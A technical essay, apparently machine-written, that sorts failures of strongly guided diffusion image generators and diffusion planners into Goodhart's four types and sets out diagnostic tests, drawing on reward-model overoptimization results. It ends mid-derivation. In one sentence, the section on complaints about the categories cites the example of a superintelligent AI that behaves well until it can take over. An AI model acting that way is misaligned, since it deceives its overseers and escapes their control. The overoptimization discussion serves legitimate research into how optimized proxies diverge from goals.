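# Failures of strongly guided generators, classified by type of Goodhart effect

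## Guided generators and the four Goodhart effects

Guidance steers a generative model while it produces an output. A diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, builds a picture out of random noise in many small steps. Guidance alters each step so that the picture better fits a text prompt, a class label or a numerical rating. A number called the guidance scale sets the strength of the change. Engineers also use guidance on planners, programs that generate a course of action. Moderate guidance usually improves the results, but strong guidance makes colours garish, pictures for the same prompt nearly identical, and plans unworkable.

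Goodhart's law offers one explanation for why strongly guided generators fail. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. In its current form, the law concerns a goal and a proxy that people can measure and influence. Guidance raises a proxy, such as a classifier's confidence that a picture shows a dog, while the user wants a good picture of a dog. Writers on AI safety have split the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each has its own remedies, so it matters which one causes a guided generator to fail.

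### From noise to a sample

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of a photograph and gives the noisy result x, along with σ, to a neural network. The network learns to recover the clean photograph by minimising the squared distance between its output and the original. Many photographs could lie beneath the same x, so the output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x. This average is the denoised prediction, D(x; σ). It is a blur of the whole dataset when the noise is heavy and close to the original photograph when the noise is light.

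The denoised prediction also supplies a direction. At each noise level the noisy data have a probability density p(x; σ), and the gradient of its logarithm points the way in which x would become more probable fastest. This gradient is the score function. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, give its link to the denoised prediction:

∇ log p(x; σ) ≈ (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

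The right-hand side is the vector from the noisy image to the denoised one, divided by the variance of the noise. So a network that has learned to remove noise has also learned the score function, apart from any errors in its denoising.

Sampling runs the process backwards. The program draws pure noise at a very high σ, computes D, moves x part of the way towards it, lowers σ to match, and repeats. In a simple scheme set out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, a step from noise level s down to noise level t replaces x by

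(t/s) x + (1 − t/s) D(x; s)

When the noise level falls from 10 to 8, for example, x moves a fifth of the way to the denoised prediction. After tens or hundreds of such steps, no noise remains. With a perfect network and infinitely small steps, the samples would follow the distribution of the training data exactly. Guidance works by changing D, which changes where the sample ends up.

Most users want a sample that fits a condition c, such as a class label or a prompt, rather than a random draw from all the data. The obvious way to get one is to give the network c as an extra input. This is enough in principle, but the results are often disappointing. Lu (2026) notes that the network may underweight or ignore c during training. Karras and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which heavily penalizes a model for leaving out any real data. The model therefore spreads some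 probability over rare regions where it has too few examples, and samples from those regions can be strange or broken images.

### Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, got round this by adding a separate classifier. Their method starts from Bayes' rule:

p(x | c) = p(x) p(c | x) / p(c)

Take the logarithm of both sides and then the gradient with respect to x. The term p(c) does not depend on x, so it vanishes:

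∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The first term on the right is the score function of an unconditional diffusion model. The second term, which comes from the classifier, is the change to the pixels that would raise the classifier's log-probability for class c fastest. Since x is noisy for most of the process, Dhariwal and Nichol had to train their classifier on noisy images.

By the algebra, adding the second term as it stands should give correct conditional samples. It did not. When they guided an unconditional model of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier put the probability of the intended class at around 50% for the finished images, yet the images did not look like that class. So they multiplied the classifier's term by a constant, here written w:

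∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(c | x)

When the guidance weight w was large enough, the classifier's confidence rose to nearly 100% and the pictures began to match their labels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images, fell from 33.0 at w = 1 to 12.0 at w = 10 (lower is better).

Multiplying the gradient of a log-probability by w is equivalent to raising the probability to the power w. The guided formula is therefore the score function of a distribution proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^w, called the tilted distribution. Suppose two images are equally probable under the unconditional model, and the classifier assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the wanted class. The tilted distribution makes the first image 1.5 times as likely as the second at w = 1, and about 26 times as likely at w = 8. Researchers originally intended guidance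 to sample from this distribution, but the samples follow a different one.

### Classifier-free guidance

Training an extra classifier on noisy images is inconvenient. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) also worried that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which adjusts an image's pixels until a classifier mislabels it. If guided images score well on quality measures that rely on classifiers, this resemblance might be the reason.

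Their method does without the classifier. Bayes' rule, rearranged, turns the classifier's gradient into a difference between two score functions:

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

One diffusion model can supply both. During training the program blanks out the condition at random, typically for about one example in ten, so that the same network learns to denoise with the condition and without it. Putting the difference in place of the classifier's gradient, and translating score functions back into denoised predictions, gives classifier-free guidance (CFG):

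D_w = D_uncond + w (D_cond − D_uncond)

Each sampling step runs the network twice, once with the condition and once without, and then extrapolates from the unconditional prediction through the conditional one. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and, for some pixel, the unconditional prediction is 0.5 and the conditional one is 0.7. Then a guidance scale of w = 1 gives 0.7 and w = 2 gives 0.9, but w = 4 gives 1.3, which is brighter than any pixel in a photograph can be. Training doesn't use the scale, so a user can run the same model at any w.

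Nearly everyone accepts the side effects of guidance because the gains are large. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the FID of DiT-XL/2, a well-known image model, falls from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at w = 1.5.

Papers define the guidance scale differently. In the formula above, w = 0 ignores the condition, w = 1 is plain conditional sampling, and values above 1 go beyond the model's own conditional prediction. Recent work such as *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) uses the same convention. Ho and Salimans wrote the combination as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, which makes w = 0 plain conditional sampling, so adding 1 to their values converts them to the scale used here.

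The same correction applies to classifier guidance when the diffusion model already takes the class as an input, because the model then supplies one power of p(c | x). Dhariwal and Nichol tested such a model. On the common scale, its FID was 10.94 with no extra guidance (w = 1), 4.59 at w = 2 and 9.11 at w = 11, so the best setting was between these extremes. In a few newer models, described in *GuidanceNFT* (2026), training builds the guidance into the network's own prediction, so users have no sampling-time scale to set back to 1.

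In classifier guidance, the proxy is the classifier's log-probability for the condition. In CFG, it is the logarithm of the ratio p(x | c) / p(x), which measures how much more probable an image becomes once the condition is given. Ho and Salimans call this an implicit classifier, but caution that the difference between two trained networks' predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier. Strictly, CFG raises a well-defined proxy only if both predictions are exact, so for real networks this description is a useful approximation.

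Karras and colleagues introduced autoguidance, a relative of CFG that keeps the formula but replaces D_uncond with the prediction of a smaller or less trained version of the same model, given the same condition. The weaker version tends to make the same mistakes more severely, so extrapolating away from its prediction reduces them. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) points out that this works even when there is no condition to amplify.

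Reward guidance adds the gradient of a rating, such as a learned estimate of how much people will like a picture. The rating is computed on the denoised prediction, and its gradient is backpropagated through the network to the noisy image. The guidance scale depends on the rating's units, so its values are not comparable to those of CFG. Setting the scale to zero turns the guidance off.

### Planners with a return target

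The same method can generate behaviour. A diffusion model can learn from a log of a robot's past runs, each recorded as a sequence of states with its return, the total reward the run earned. The model learns to produce such sequences from noise, just as it learns to produce photographs, with the return as the condition. To plan, the user asks for a trajectory with a specified high return, called the return target. Other planners generate only the next action and take a return target in the same way.

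Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, built a system of this sort, the Decision Diffuser. They rescaled the returns in their data to between 0 and 1 and conditioned the model on a return of 1. The model generates a sequence of future states from the current state. A second network infers the action that leads to the next state in the plan, the robot takes that action, and the system plans again. They argue that conditioning on the return was not enough, because the data consisted of mediocre runs and the model learned mediocre habits from them. They therefore used CFG to draw out the best behaviour in the data, extrapolating from the plan generated without a target return past the plan generated with one.

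A planner like this has two settings where an image generator has one. The return target sets what the user asks for, and the guidance scale, w, sets how hard the sampler pushes towards it. A target beyond the data can cause failure even at w = 1, because the network was never trained on that condition. A large w can distort the plan even when the target is ordinary. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) treats the two settings as independent, trying scales from 1 to 6 and targets from 0.5 to 1.5. The upper end of the target range is well above the best return in the normalised data. The study also tests a method with neither setting, which generates many candidate plans and selects among them without altering them, whereas guidance changes a plan while it is forming.

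In a planner, the proxy is the model's estimate of how likely a trajectory is to have the target return. The goal is the reward the robot collects when it acts.

### The four types

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed the four types, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave simple models of the types and subdivided them. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, or proxy. In the running example, a head teacher wants a mathematics team of pupils who understand the subject (G) and chooses them by exam mark (M).

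Regressional Goodhart has the plainest model:

M = G + noise

A mark reflects understanding plus luck, such as a question that came up in class the week before. Pupils with the highest marks tend to have had both, so their understanding is above average, but by less than their marks are. If understanding and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary by equal amounts, then pupils who score 20 marks above the average typically owe only 10 of those marks to better understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no one can avoid this effect while the proxy is inexact. Garrabrant nonetheless considers it the most benign of the four, because the pupil with the top mark is still the most likely to have the best understanding.

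Extremal Goodhart sets in when selection reaches a region where the learned link between proxy and goal no longer holds. It has two forms. Manheim and Garrabrant call one of them model insufficiency and write it as

M = G(s) + G′(s)

where s is the state of the system, here a particular pupil, and G′ is the error left by an oversimplified model. Say the head teacher has studied pupils with marks between 40 and 70 and concluded that every extra mark reflects the same extra understanding. Near the top of the range, speed and neatness may separate pupils more than understanding does. The true curve bends there, and the head teacher's straight line does not. One and the same relationship holds for all pupils; the fault lies in an approximation that was good enough in the middle.

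The other form is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs beyond some threshold a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

Suppose almost everybody who scores above 95 is repeating the year and has sat the same paper before. The head teacher's rule may be exactly right for every mark up to 95 and still fail above that, because a different process produces the higher marks. Fitting the rule to the ordinary pupils, however carefully, would not have revealed this.

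In both types so far the head teacher only selects. Causal Goodhart requires somebody to step in and change something, after which the proxy moves and the goal does not follow as expected. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene:

- On a shared cause. Fluent reading helps pupils both to learn mathematics and to do well in exams. The school drills every pupil to the same high standard of reading. Marks and understanding may both go up, but pupils no longer differ in one of the things that tied the two together, so marks now track understanding less closely and further pressure on them achieves less.
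- On an intermediary. Understanding leads to correct answers, and correct answers lead to marks. A teacher who dictates the answers breaks into the middle of that chain, and marks rise while understanding stays where it was.
- On the metric itself. The teacher alters the marks in the register. Nothing else in the school changes.

In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, which he attributed to most AI not acting in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. That judgement is worth revisiting for guided generators, because guidance intervenes on an output at every step as it forms.

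Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with goals of its own, who exploits the fact that somebody is optimizing the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases by whether the person in charge has offered an incentive. Without one, the agent simply exploits a selection that it knows is coming. A tutoring firm wants its own clients on the team, whatever they understand. It puts forward those clients who are quick at exam technique, and the head teacher, choosing by marks, then picks the firm's clients without meaning to. In their model the head teacher's metric is

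M_R = G_R + X

where G_R is understanding and X is everything else that affects a mark. The agent selects on G_A · X, its own goal multiplied by that same X. In the pool as a whole X may have nothing to do with the firm's interests. Among the pupils who get through, it does.

When the person in charge does offer an incentive, the result is a cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The agent's new goal is its old goal plus the metric. If the head teacher offers a prize for high marks, pupils may get hold of past papers and memorise the answers, using a cause of high marks that the head teacher had not expected. This is a causal effect brought about by someone other than the head teacher. In the non-causal version, the agent selects without changing anything. A class teacher who earns a bonus for high marks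 might enter only the pupils who scored best in a practice test, which adds another round of selection on luck.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, which is easy to forget because machine learning also uses "adversarial" in another sense. In "adversarial attack", the word describes a method of altering inputs, whether or not anyone with a rival goal is involved.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four types often occur together. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conjecture that as optimization grows stronger, regressional effects tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial ones. They present this as a rough generalization, without experimental evidence. Guided generators are a good place to look for this order because the guidance scale quantifies the optimization pressure, and anyone with a trained model can increase it.

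### The failures

Strong guidance and ambitious return targets give rise to seven problems that call for a diagnosis:

- Samples crowd against the edge of the region where real data can occur, or leave it.
- Colour and contrast climb beyond anything in natural photographs.
- Outputs for the same condition become alike, and whole varieties of the subject disappear.
- Gradients from a classifier or a reward model leave fine textures that raise the rating and depict nothing.
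- A planner that receives a target above any return in its data can produce worse plans than it would for a modest one.
- Where chance affects the return, a planner can copy actions that happened to precede a good outcome but were not good choices.
- Some errors leave the usual quality measures unchanged, or even improve them, so that nobody tuning the scale by those measures would notice.

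## How to decide which type a failure belongs to

The Goodhart type of each of these failures depends on the goal and the proxy, so a diagnosis has to name both first. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse.

### The proxy and the goal

The candidate proxies are a classifier's probability for the wanted class, the ratio of probabilities implied by CFG's two predictions, a reward model's rating, and a planner's estimate of whether a trajectory will earn the target return. Running the classifier or reward model on a finished image shows whether guidance raised its output. CFG's ratio is harder to check because a diffusion model doesn't directly output the probability of an image.

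The goal depends on the user. An illustrator wants one good picture of a dog. A researcher who generates ten thousand pictures of dogs to train a classifier wants breeds, poses and backgrounds in realistic proportions. The owner of a robot wants a plan that works. If strong guidance produces ten thousand excellent but nearly identical spaniels, they will satisfy the illustrator but be useless to the researcher.

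The researcher's goal is also harder to fit to the theory. In Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the proxy and the goal each assign a number to the same state of the system. For the illustrator, that state is a single image. The researcher wants variety, which is a property of a whole set of images, so the state has to be the set. A proxy that rates images one at a time doesn't measure variety, and making its ratings more accurate wouldn't change that.

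With proxy and goal fixed, five tests help to separate the types. Each can mislead when used alone.

### Replace the data with a bell curve

Garrabrant separates regressional from extremal effects with a simple case in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. When the proxy and the goal follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), regressional effects remain but extremal ones disappear.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what the regressional effect looks like. Suppose the proxy M is the goal G plus independent Gaussian noise, and measure both from their averages. Among outputs with a proxy value of m, the expected goal is

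m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

If the goal has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, then four fifths of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the goal. This share is the same at every value of the proxy, so the goal keeps rising as long as the proxy does. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds when the noise isn't Gaussian but is confined to a very small range.

The formula describes selection, but it also holds for ideal steering. Reward guidance is meant to multiply each output's probability by exp(λM), where λ is the guidance strength. In the Gaussian case, this raises the average goal by λ Var(G) and the average noise by λ Var(noise). With the same variances, λ = 3 raises the average proxy by 15 and the average goal by 12, which is again four fifths of the proxy's gain. Something else must therefore explain a goal that rises and then falls while the proxy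 keeps rising.

Garrabrant illustrates an extremal effect with the same bell curve, but discards every point outside a large circle. Suppose we draw some points and keep the one with the highest proxy. As we draw more, the chosen point at first improves on both proxy and goal. With enough draws, it ends up near the top of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum but the goal is only average, because the boundary now determines the outcome instead of the correlation. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond it.

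Photographs aren't Gaussian, so in practice the test is to run the same guidance formula on artificial Gaussian data, where every quantity can be calculated. A failure that still appears with this data doesn't depend on a boundary or a change of regime.

A failure that disappears in the Gaussian case is harder to interpret, because that case removes both the boundary and the possibility of very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on how often large discrepancies between proxy and goal occur (the tail of the discrepancy). They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

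Suppose that a clerk occasionally adds 500 marks to a random pupil's paper in the head teacher's exam. The error is unrelated to understanding, and every pupil's mark still equals understanding plus noise. In a large school, the highest marks will all be clerical errors, and the pupils who receive them will be average mathematicians. This failure is regressional by definition, but the test would classify it as extremal because it disappears when the noise is Gaussian. Telling the two types apart requires checking how the proxy's errors are distributed on ordinary outputs.

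### Select instead of steering

Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart by the fact that it disappears when people select cases where the proxy is already high instead of acting to raise it. With a generator, this means producing many samples without extra guidance and keeping those with the highest proxy values, which engineers call best-of-n. If the selected samples are sound but guided samples with the same proxy value are broken, this suggests that the guidance caused the failure.

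In theory, guided sampling and selection should give the same results. A user could draw from the tilted distribution by selection alone, generating images from the unconditional model and keeping each with probability p(c | x)^w. At w = 8, this would keep 43% of images to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, and less than 2% of those to which it gives 0.6. Manheim and Garrabrant count this sort of probabilistic choice as selection, so a sampler that truly reached the tilted distribution would be immune to causal Goodhart at any guidance scale. Real guided samplers don't reach it, which makes a causal effect possible.

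Such an effect can occur without any mistake about how things work. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator with a good model of wind speeds builds windmills wherever the wind is strong. Enough windmills slow the wind, and the model no longer holds. Guidance is similar because each altered step produces the noisy image that the network takes as input at the next step.

The trouble with this test is that selection can't reach very far. Best-of-n makes any given output at most n times as likely as it was before. If the unguided model produces a certain kind of garish picture once in a billion attempts, the best of 60,000 samples will be such a picture at most six times in 100,000. Gao and colleagues express the reach of selection as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

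KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Their largest experiment, with n = 60,000, reached about 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples.

Strong guidance can push outputs off the support, the region where real data can occur, and an unguided model almost never generates anything there. A failure that disappears under selection may therefore be causal, meaning that steering produced it, or extremal, meaning that it belongs to a region the selected samples didn't reach. If the failure also appears among selected samples, steering isn't needed to produce it.

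A fairer comparison uses modest guidance scales, at which guided and selected samples cover the same range of proxy values. It matches the samples on proxy value rather than KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to earn higher ratings, and found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When they plotted the results against the proxy instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

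### Remove the approximations

Some failures come from poor execution, either because the network's predictions contain errors or because the sampler takes too few steps. Researchers can remove both defects by using artificial data. *Guidance as Variance Matching*, by Ali Backour and colleagues, uses ten Gaussian clusters spaced around an ellipse, for which Bayes' rule gives the exact denoised prediction at every noise level. Backour and colleagues prove that, for an ordinary sampler without guidance, doubling the number of steps halves the bound on the remaining error if the predictions are exact and the data are smooth.

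If smaller sampling steps fix a failure, it does not belong to any Goodhart type, because it came from numerical error in the sampler and not from the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

If a failure disappears when exact score functions replace the network's learned ones, the network's errors caused it. This usually indicates the model-insufficiency form of extremal Goodhart, in which an approximation that works well where data are plentiful works badly in the regions where guidance pushes samples. But if the errors are just as large on ordinary samples, guidance is amplifying noise that was already there, and the effect is closer to regressional Goodhart.

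A failure that persists after both changes must come from the guidance formula or the proxy. Theorems about exact score functions help to establish this for samples at the edge of the data.

This test is hard to apply to photographs. For a finite set of training images, the exact denoised prediction is a weighted average of all of them, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input. A sampler that followed it perfectly would only reproduce training images. A useful image model creates new pictures because it departs from this exact solution, so there is no well-defined error-free version of the model to compare it with.

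The usual substitute for the truth is a much larger network. Backour and colleagues measure the errors of smaller versions of EDM2, a family of image models, against the XL version. This substitute is imperfect, since the smaller L version had a lower denoising error than XL at one of the noise levels they examined.

### Ask a second scorer

Garrabrant suggests optimizing one proxy and using another, with independent errors, to estimate how good the result is. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they set aside some data for testing.

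Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, in place of human judges. They had it compare pairs of answers written by a language model, then used the results to train smaller reward models, which served as proxies. As they optimized answers against a proxy, the proxy's rating kept rising, while the gold rating rose and then fell.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy rated a sponge highest, at 0.23, and the gold model rated it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's highest-rated was one about a tornado, at 0.90, which the gold model rated −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy rated a pothole highest, and the gold rating recovered to 0.55. Gold ratings for individual questions are this erratic, and their rise and fall shows clearly only in averages over many questions.

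Disagreement between scorers shows that the proxy overstates the quality of the output, but not why, since regressional effects alone would produce a gap. The shape of the gap is more informative. If the second rating gains a constant fraction of what the first gains, the pattern fits the regressional formula. If the second rating starts to fall, there is another cause, such as a boundary or rare, very large errors.

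A classifier trained to withstand small changes to pixels can show only whether a high rating depended on a weakness peculiar to the original classifier. Agreement between two scorers is weak evidence if they could share a fault, as preference models trained on similar judgements may. Gao and colleagues warn that results from their artificial set-up may not carry over to the real world because of correlations between reward models.

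The choice of second scorer also affects where a failure seems to begin. Backour and colleagues tried 42 guidance scales on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, and recorded which scale was best on each of several standard measures. Some use an older image-recognition network, Inception, and others use a newer one, DINOv2.

| Quality measure | What it assesses | Best guidance scale |
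|---|---|---|
| Recall (Inception) | How much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover | 1.0 |
| FID (Inception) | Distance between generated and real images as a whole | 1.6 |
| Fréchet distance (DINOv2) | The same, with the newer network | 2.4 |
| Precision (Inception) | How many generated images resemble real ones | 3.5 |
| Precision (DINOv2) | The same, with the newer network | 4.1 |
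| CLIP | How well images match their prompts | 11.5 |

Guidance at w = 5 is already well past the best setting by FID but still too weak by CLIP. Every measure in the table is itself a proxy for some goal, so the second scorer has to suit the goal chosen at the outset. Recall, for example, is suitable if the goal is a faithful set, but not if it is one good picture.

### Look for another agent

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent, which could be an advertiser but not a sampler or a classifier's gradient. For example, a drinks company might flood the web with attractive pictures captioned "award-winning photograph", all of which include its bottle. It would do this because it expects image models to learn from the pictures and users to guide strongly towards that phrase. If bottles then start to appear in guided pictures, the effect is adversarial.

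Inspecting the pictures could not settle this, because the same bottles might have entered the data simply because prize-winning photographers like them. The evidence has to come from the history of the data, the rating system or the environment in which a planner acts. When an agent has reason to hide, failing to find such evidence does little to rule one out.

The other four tests still apply if a failure is adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that an adversary causes damage through the other types, by worsening regressional effects, creating extremal ones or intervening in the causes of the metric. The label "adversarial" identifies who is responsible for the failure, and one of the other three labels is still needed to explain how it works.

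### How the types fared in language models

Gao and colleagues went on to sort their own results by the four types, which makes their work the closest precedent for a classification of guided generators. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimized outputs. For best-of-n, they found that the gold rating follows

R = d (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The rating climbs until d reaches α/2β and falls from there on. They chose this formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment with n = 60,000, and the formula held. For reinforcement learning, they replaced βd inside the bracket with β log d.

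"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" assigns regressional Goodhart to the straight part of the curve. The slope there, α, is smaller than the slope of the proxy's own rating, and the difference measures how much of the optimization went into selecting noise. The paper attributes the downturn, and hence most of β, to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to rate longer answers higher without limit. β also fell smoothly as the proxy models got larger, which the paper interprets as growing robustness. This is consistent with attributing β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

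This is an interpretation of a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues did not remove one mechanism to see whether its term disappeared, and a heavy-tailed error could also bend the curve.

Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones. Length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be both long and good, in which case choosing long answers wouldn't make them more informative. By Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definitions, however, this example isn't causal when the method is best-of-n, which only selects among answers. They argue that selecting on a misunderstood cause produces regressional or extremal effects. Reinforcement learning is closer to an intervention because it changes the model that writes the answers. Gao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods therefore comes close to the test of selecting instead of steering.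 At equal proxy ratings, reinforcement learning had a lower gold rating than best-of-n at first, but it later reached a higher peak. This is little evidence of a large causal effect in their setting.

They did not expect to capture adversarial Goodhart, since they judged their models too weak to carry out an adversarial strategy. They also suggested studying other ways of applying optimization pressure in the same way, including the Decision Transformer, which takes a target return and generates actions to match it. There, they suggested comparing the return users ask for with the return they get.

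### Complaints about the categories

Some criticisms of the taxonomy affect how useful its labels are. One is that the "regressional" type applies Goodhart's law too broadly, because Goodhart's original remark requires a regularity to collapse. If taller people are better at basketball on average, and this remains true among the very tallest, then height is an imperfect measure of ability, but it gets no worse when a coach starts selecting on it.

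In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which comes from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz counts a disappointing result as a Goodhart failure only if people who see it can also see that they should have acted differently. Simple additive noise is mild by that standard, because it doesn't change which action is best. Mateusz sorts failures by what the person in charge got wrong: which things cause which, the shape of the relationship between them, or the distribution of the random parts. A separate dimension is whether the belief was wrong from the start, went out of date, or became false because of the person's own action.

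Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of the complaint, noting that nobody had formally defined the older terms and that their own categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. Keeping the regressional type is still useful in practice, because people are routinely surprised by how far the best-rated option falls short of its rating, and a diagnosis needs a name for failures that consist only of this shortfall. For guided generators, a purely regressional failure means that raising the guidance scale improved the output less than expected, not that it made the output worse.

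Others object that "adversarial" is too broad. Garrabrant's examples range from basketball players who lie about their height to a superintelligent AI that behaves well until it has the power to take over. The label also refers to agents, while the others refer to statistics or causes, so the categories are bound to overlap. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a borderline case, in which people who gain power find that others agree with them more. This seems adversarial if the others are deliberately flattering them, but regressional if they defer to status without any plan. Manheim and Garrabrant responded to the category's breadth by dividing it into cases with and without incentives.

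*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says the taxonomy offers useful insight but doesn't fully formalise the problem. There is no proof that the four types cover every case or exclude one another, so a failure may fit two types or none.

### Whether guidance optimizes a proxy at all

CFG may not work by increasing a proxy. If it doesn't, classifying its failures by Goodhart type could be a mistake.

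Backour and colleagues first tested whether guidance corrects the network's errors. They added noise to real images and measured how well Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could recover them. At every step, the denoising error was higher at the published guidance scale of w = 4.5 than at w = 1, by up to a factor of four. For most of the models they examined, the scale with the lowest error was at or below 1. Guidance at the usual strength therefore makes each prediction less accurate, even though it improves the finished pictures.

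Their explanation rests on variance. Suppose that a certain pixel is black (0) in half of all photographs and white (1) in the other half, so that its variance is 0.25. Under heavy noise the network can't tell which it is, and the best prediction is 0.5 every time, which has no variance at all. In general, denoised predictions vary less than real images do. Extrapolation spreads them out again. Backour and colleagues therefore propose choosing w so that, averaged over the noise levels, the guided predictions vary exactly as much as the data:

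Var(D_w) = Var(data)

Solving this equation requires some real images and the two predictions for each of them, but no generated pictures and no quality measure.

The rule predicts the published guidance scales of eleven models for images, video, audio, human motion and simulated worlds with a median error of 12%. Practitioners seem to have picked most of these scales by hand. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rule gives 7.44 and the published scale is 7.5. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it gives 4.14 and the published scale is 4.5. The researchers know of no earlier theory of guidance that predicts these numbers.

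Matching the amount of variance isn't enough by itself. When they added random noise of the right size to the predictions, every quality measure got worse. The variation has to lie in directions in which the clean image is still uncertain, and they argue that the difference between two networks supplies these directions. Suppose that a network's prediction behaves like the average of m random clean images that could lie beneath the noise. Its scatter is then a copy of the true uncertainty with 1/m of the variance. If the stronger network averages m₁ such images and the weaker one m₀, and the two are independent, the guided prediction has the full variance when

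w²/m₁ + (1 − w)²/m₀ = 1

With m₁ = 20 and m₀ = 10, the solutions are about 3.2 and −1.9. The negative solution implies that guidance might also work when the weaker model extrapolates away from the stronger one. Backour and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a model trained on different pictures, and each improved when guided away from the other. Both models receive the same prompt, so guidance has no condition to amplify.

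The largest EDM2 model is a conspicuous exception to the rule. The rule gives a CFG scale of 5.73, compared with the published 1.20, and an autoguidance scale of 9.45, compared with the published 2.05. Backour and colleagues doubt the published values, which were chosen to minimize FID. In their informal blind poll on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 41 voters preferred the rule's scale to the FID-optimal one in 75% of comparisons. But the researchers held no such poll for EDM2, and their autoguidance scale for that model worsened five of the six measures they report, with FID rising from 4.41 to 30.20. A bias in FID alone is unlikely to explain worse results on so many measures.

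Classifier guidance and reward guidance follow the gradient of an explicit rating, and a return target is an explicit request, so the proxy is clear in these cases. With CFG, the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) may well rise with the guidance scale w, but this may not be why images improve at moderate scales or break down at high ones. Classifying a CFG failure as a Goodhart effect therefore requires evidence that pressure towards the condition caused it.

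Autoguidance can serve as a control because both of its predictions receive the same condition. If a failure also appears under autoguidance, amplifying the condition isn't necessary to produce it. A second check is whether the guidance scale exceeds the variance-matched scale. Above that scale, guided predictions vary more than real images do, which could cause damage even without a proxy.

Neither check makes the Goodhart reading of CFG redundant. Backour and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers the errors in the two predictions but not the difference between them that comes from information in the condition. In their tests on a small EDM2 model, that information accounted for almost all of the difference between the predictions at high noise levels, where guidance made FID worse. At lower noise levels, where guidance helped, the difference was smaller than the model's own error.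 The condition therefore influences guidance most at the noise levels where CFG does harm.

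## Samples pushed to the edge of the data and past it

The tilted distribution is p(x) multiplied by a power of the class probability, so it gives zero probability to any image that the data could never contain. A sampler that drew from it exactly would stay within the support of the data at any guidance scale. Real guided samples crowd against the edge of the support, and at high scales some leave it. They can leave because guidance does not sample exactly from the tilted distribution.

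### Tilting and adding noise in the wrong order

On clean images, the guidance formula is exactly the score function of the tilted distribution. But sampling begins in heavy noise, where the sampler needs the score function of noisy tilted data, which means tilting the clean data first and then adding noise. Guidance adds the noise first and tilts afterwards. Write p_w(x) for the tilted distribution and p_w(x; σ) for the same distribution with noise added. Then, in general,

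∇ log p_w(x; σ) ≠ (1 − w) ∇ log p(x; σ) + w ∇ log p(x | c; σ)

Following the left side would lead a sampler to the tilted distribution, but CFG follows the right side. The two sides are equal at w = 1 and usually differ when w > 1. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a failure of tilting and adding noise to commute.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived the push that would be correct. Applied to a condition c, it is

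∇ log E[ p(c | x₀)^w | x ]

where the average runs over the clean images x₀ that could lie beneath the noisy image x. Guidance uses this instead:

w ∇ log E[ p(c | x₀) | x ]

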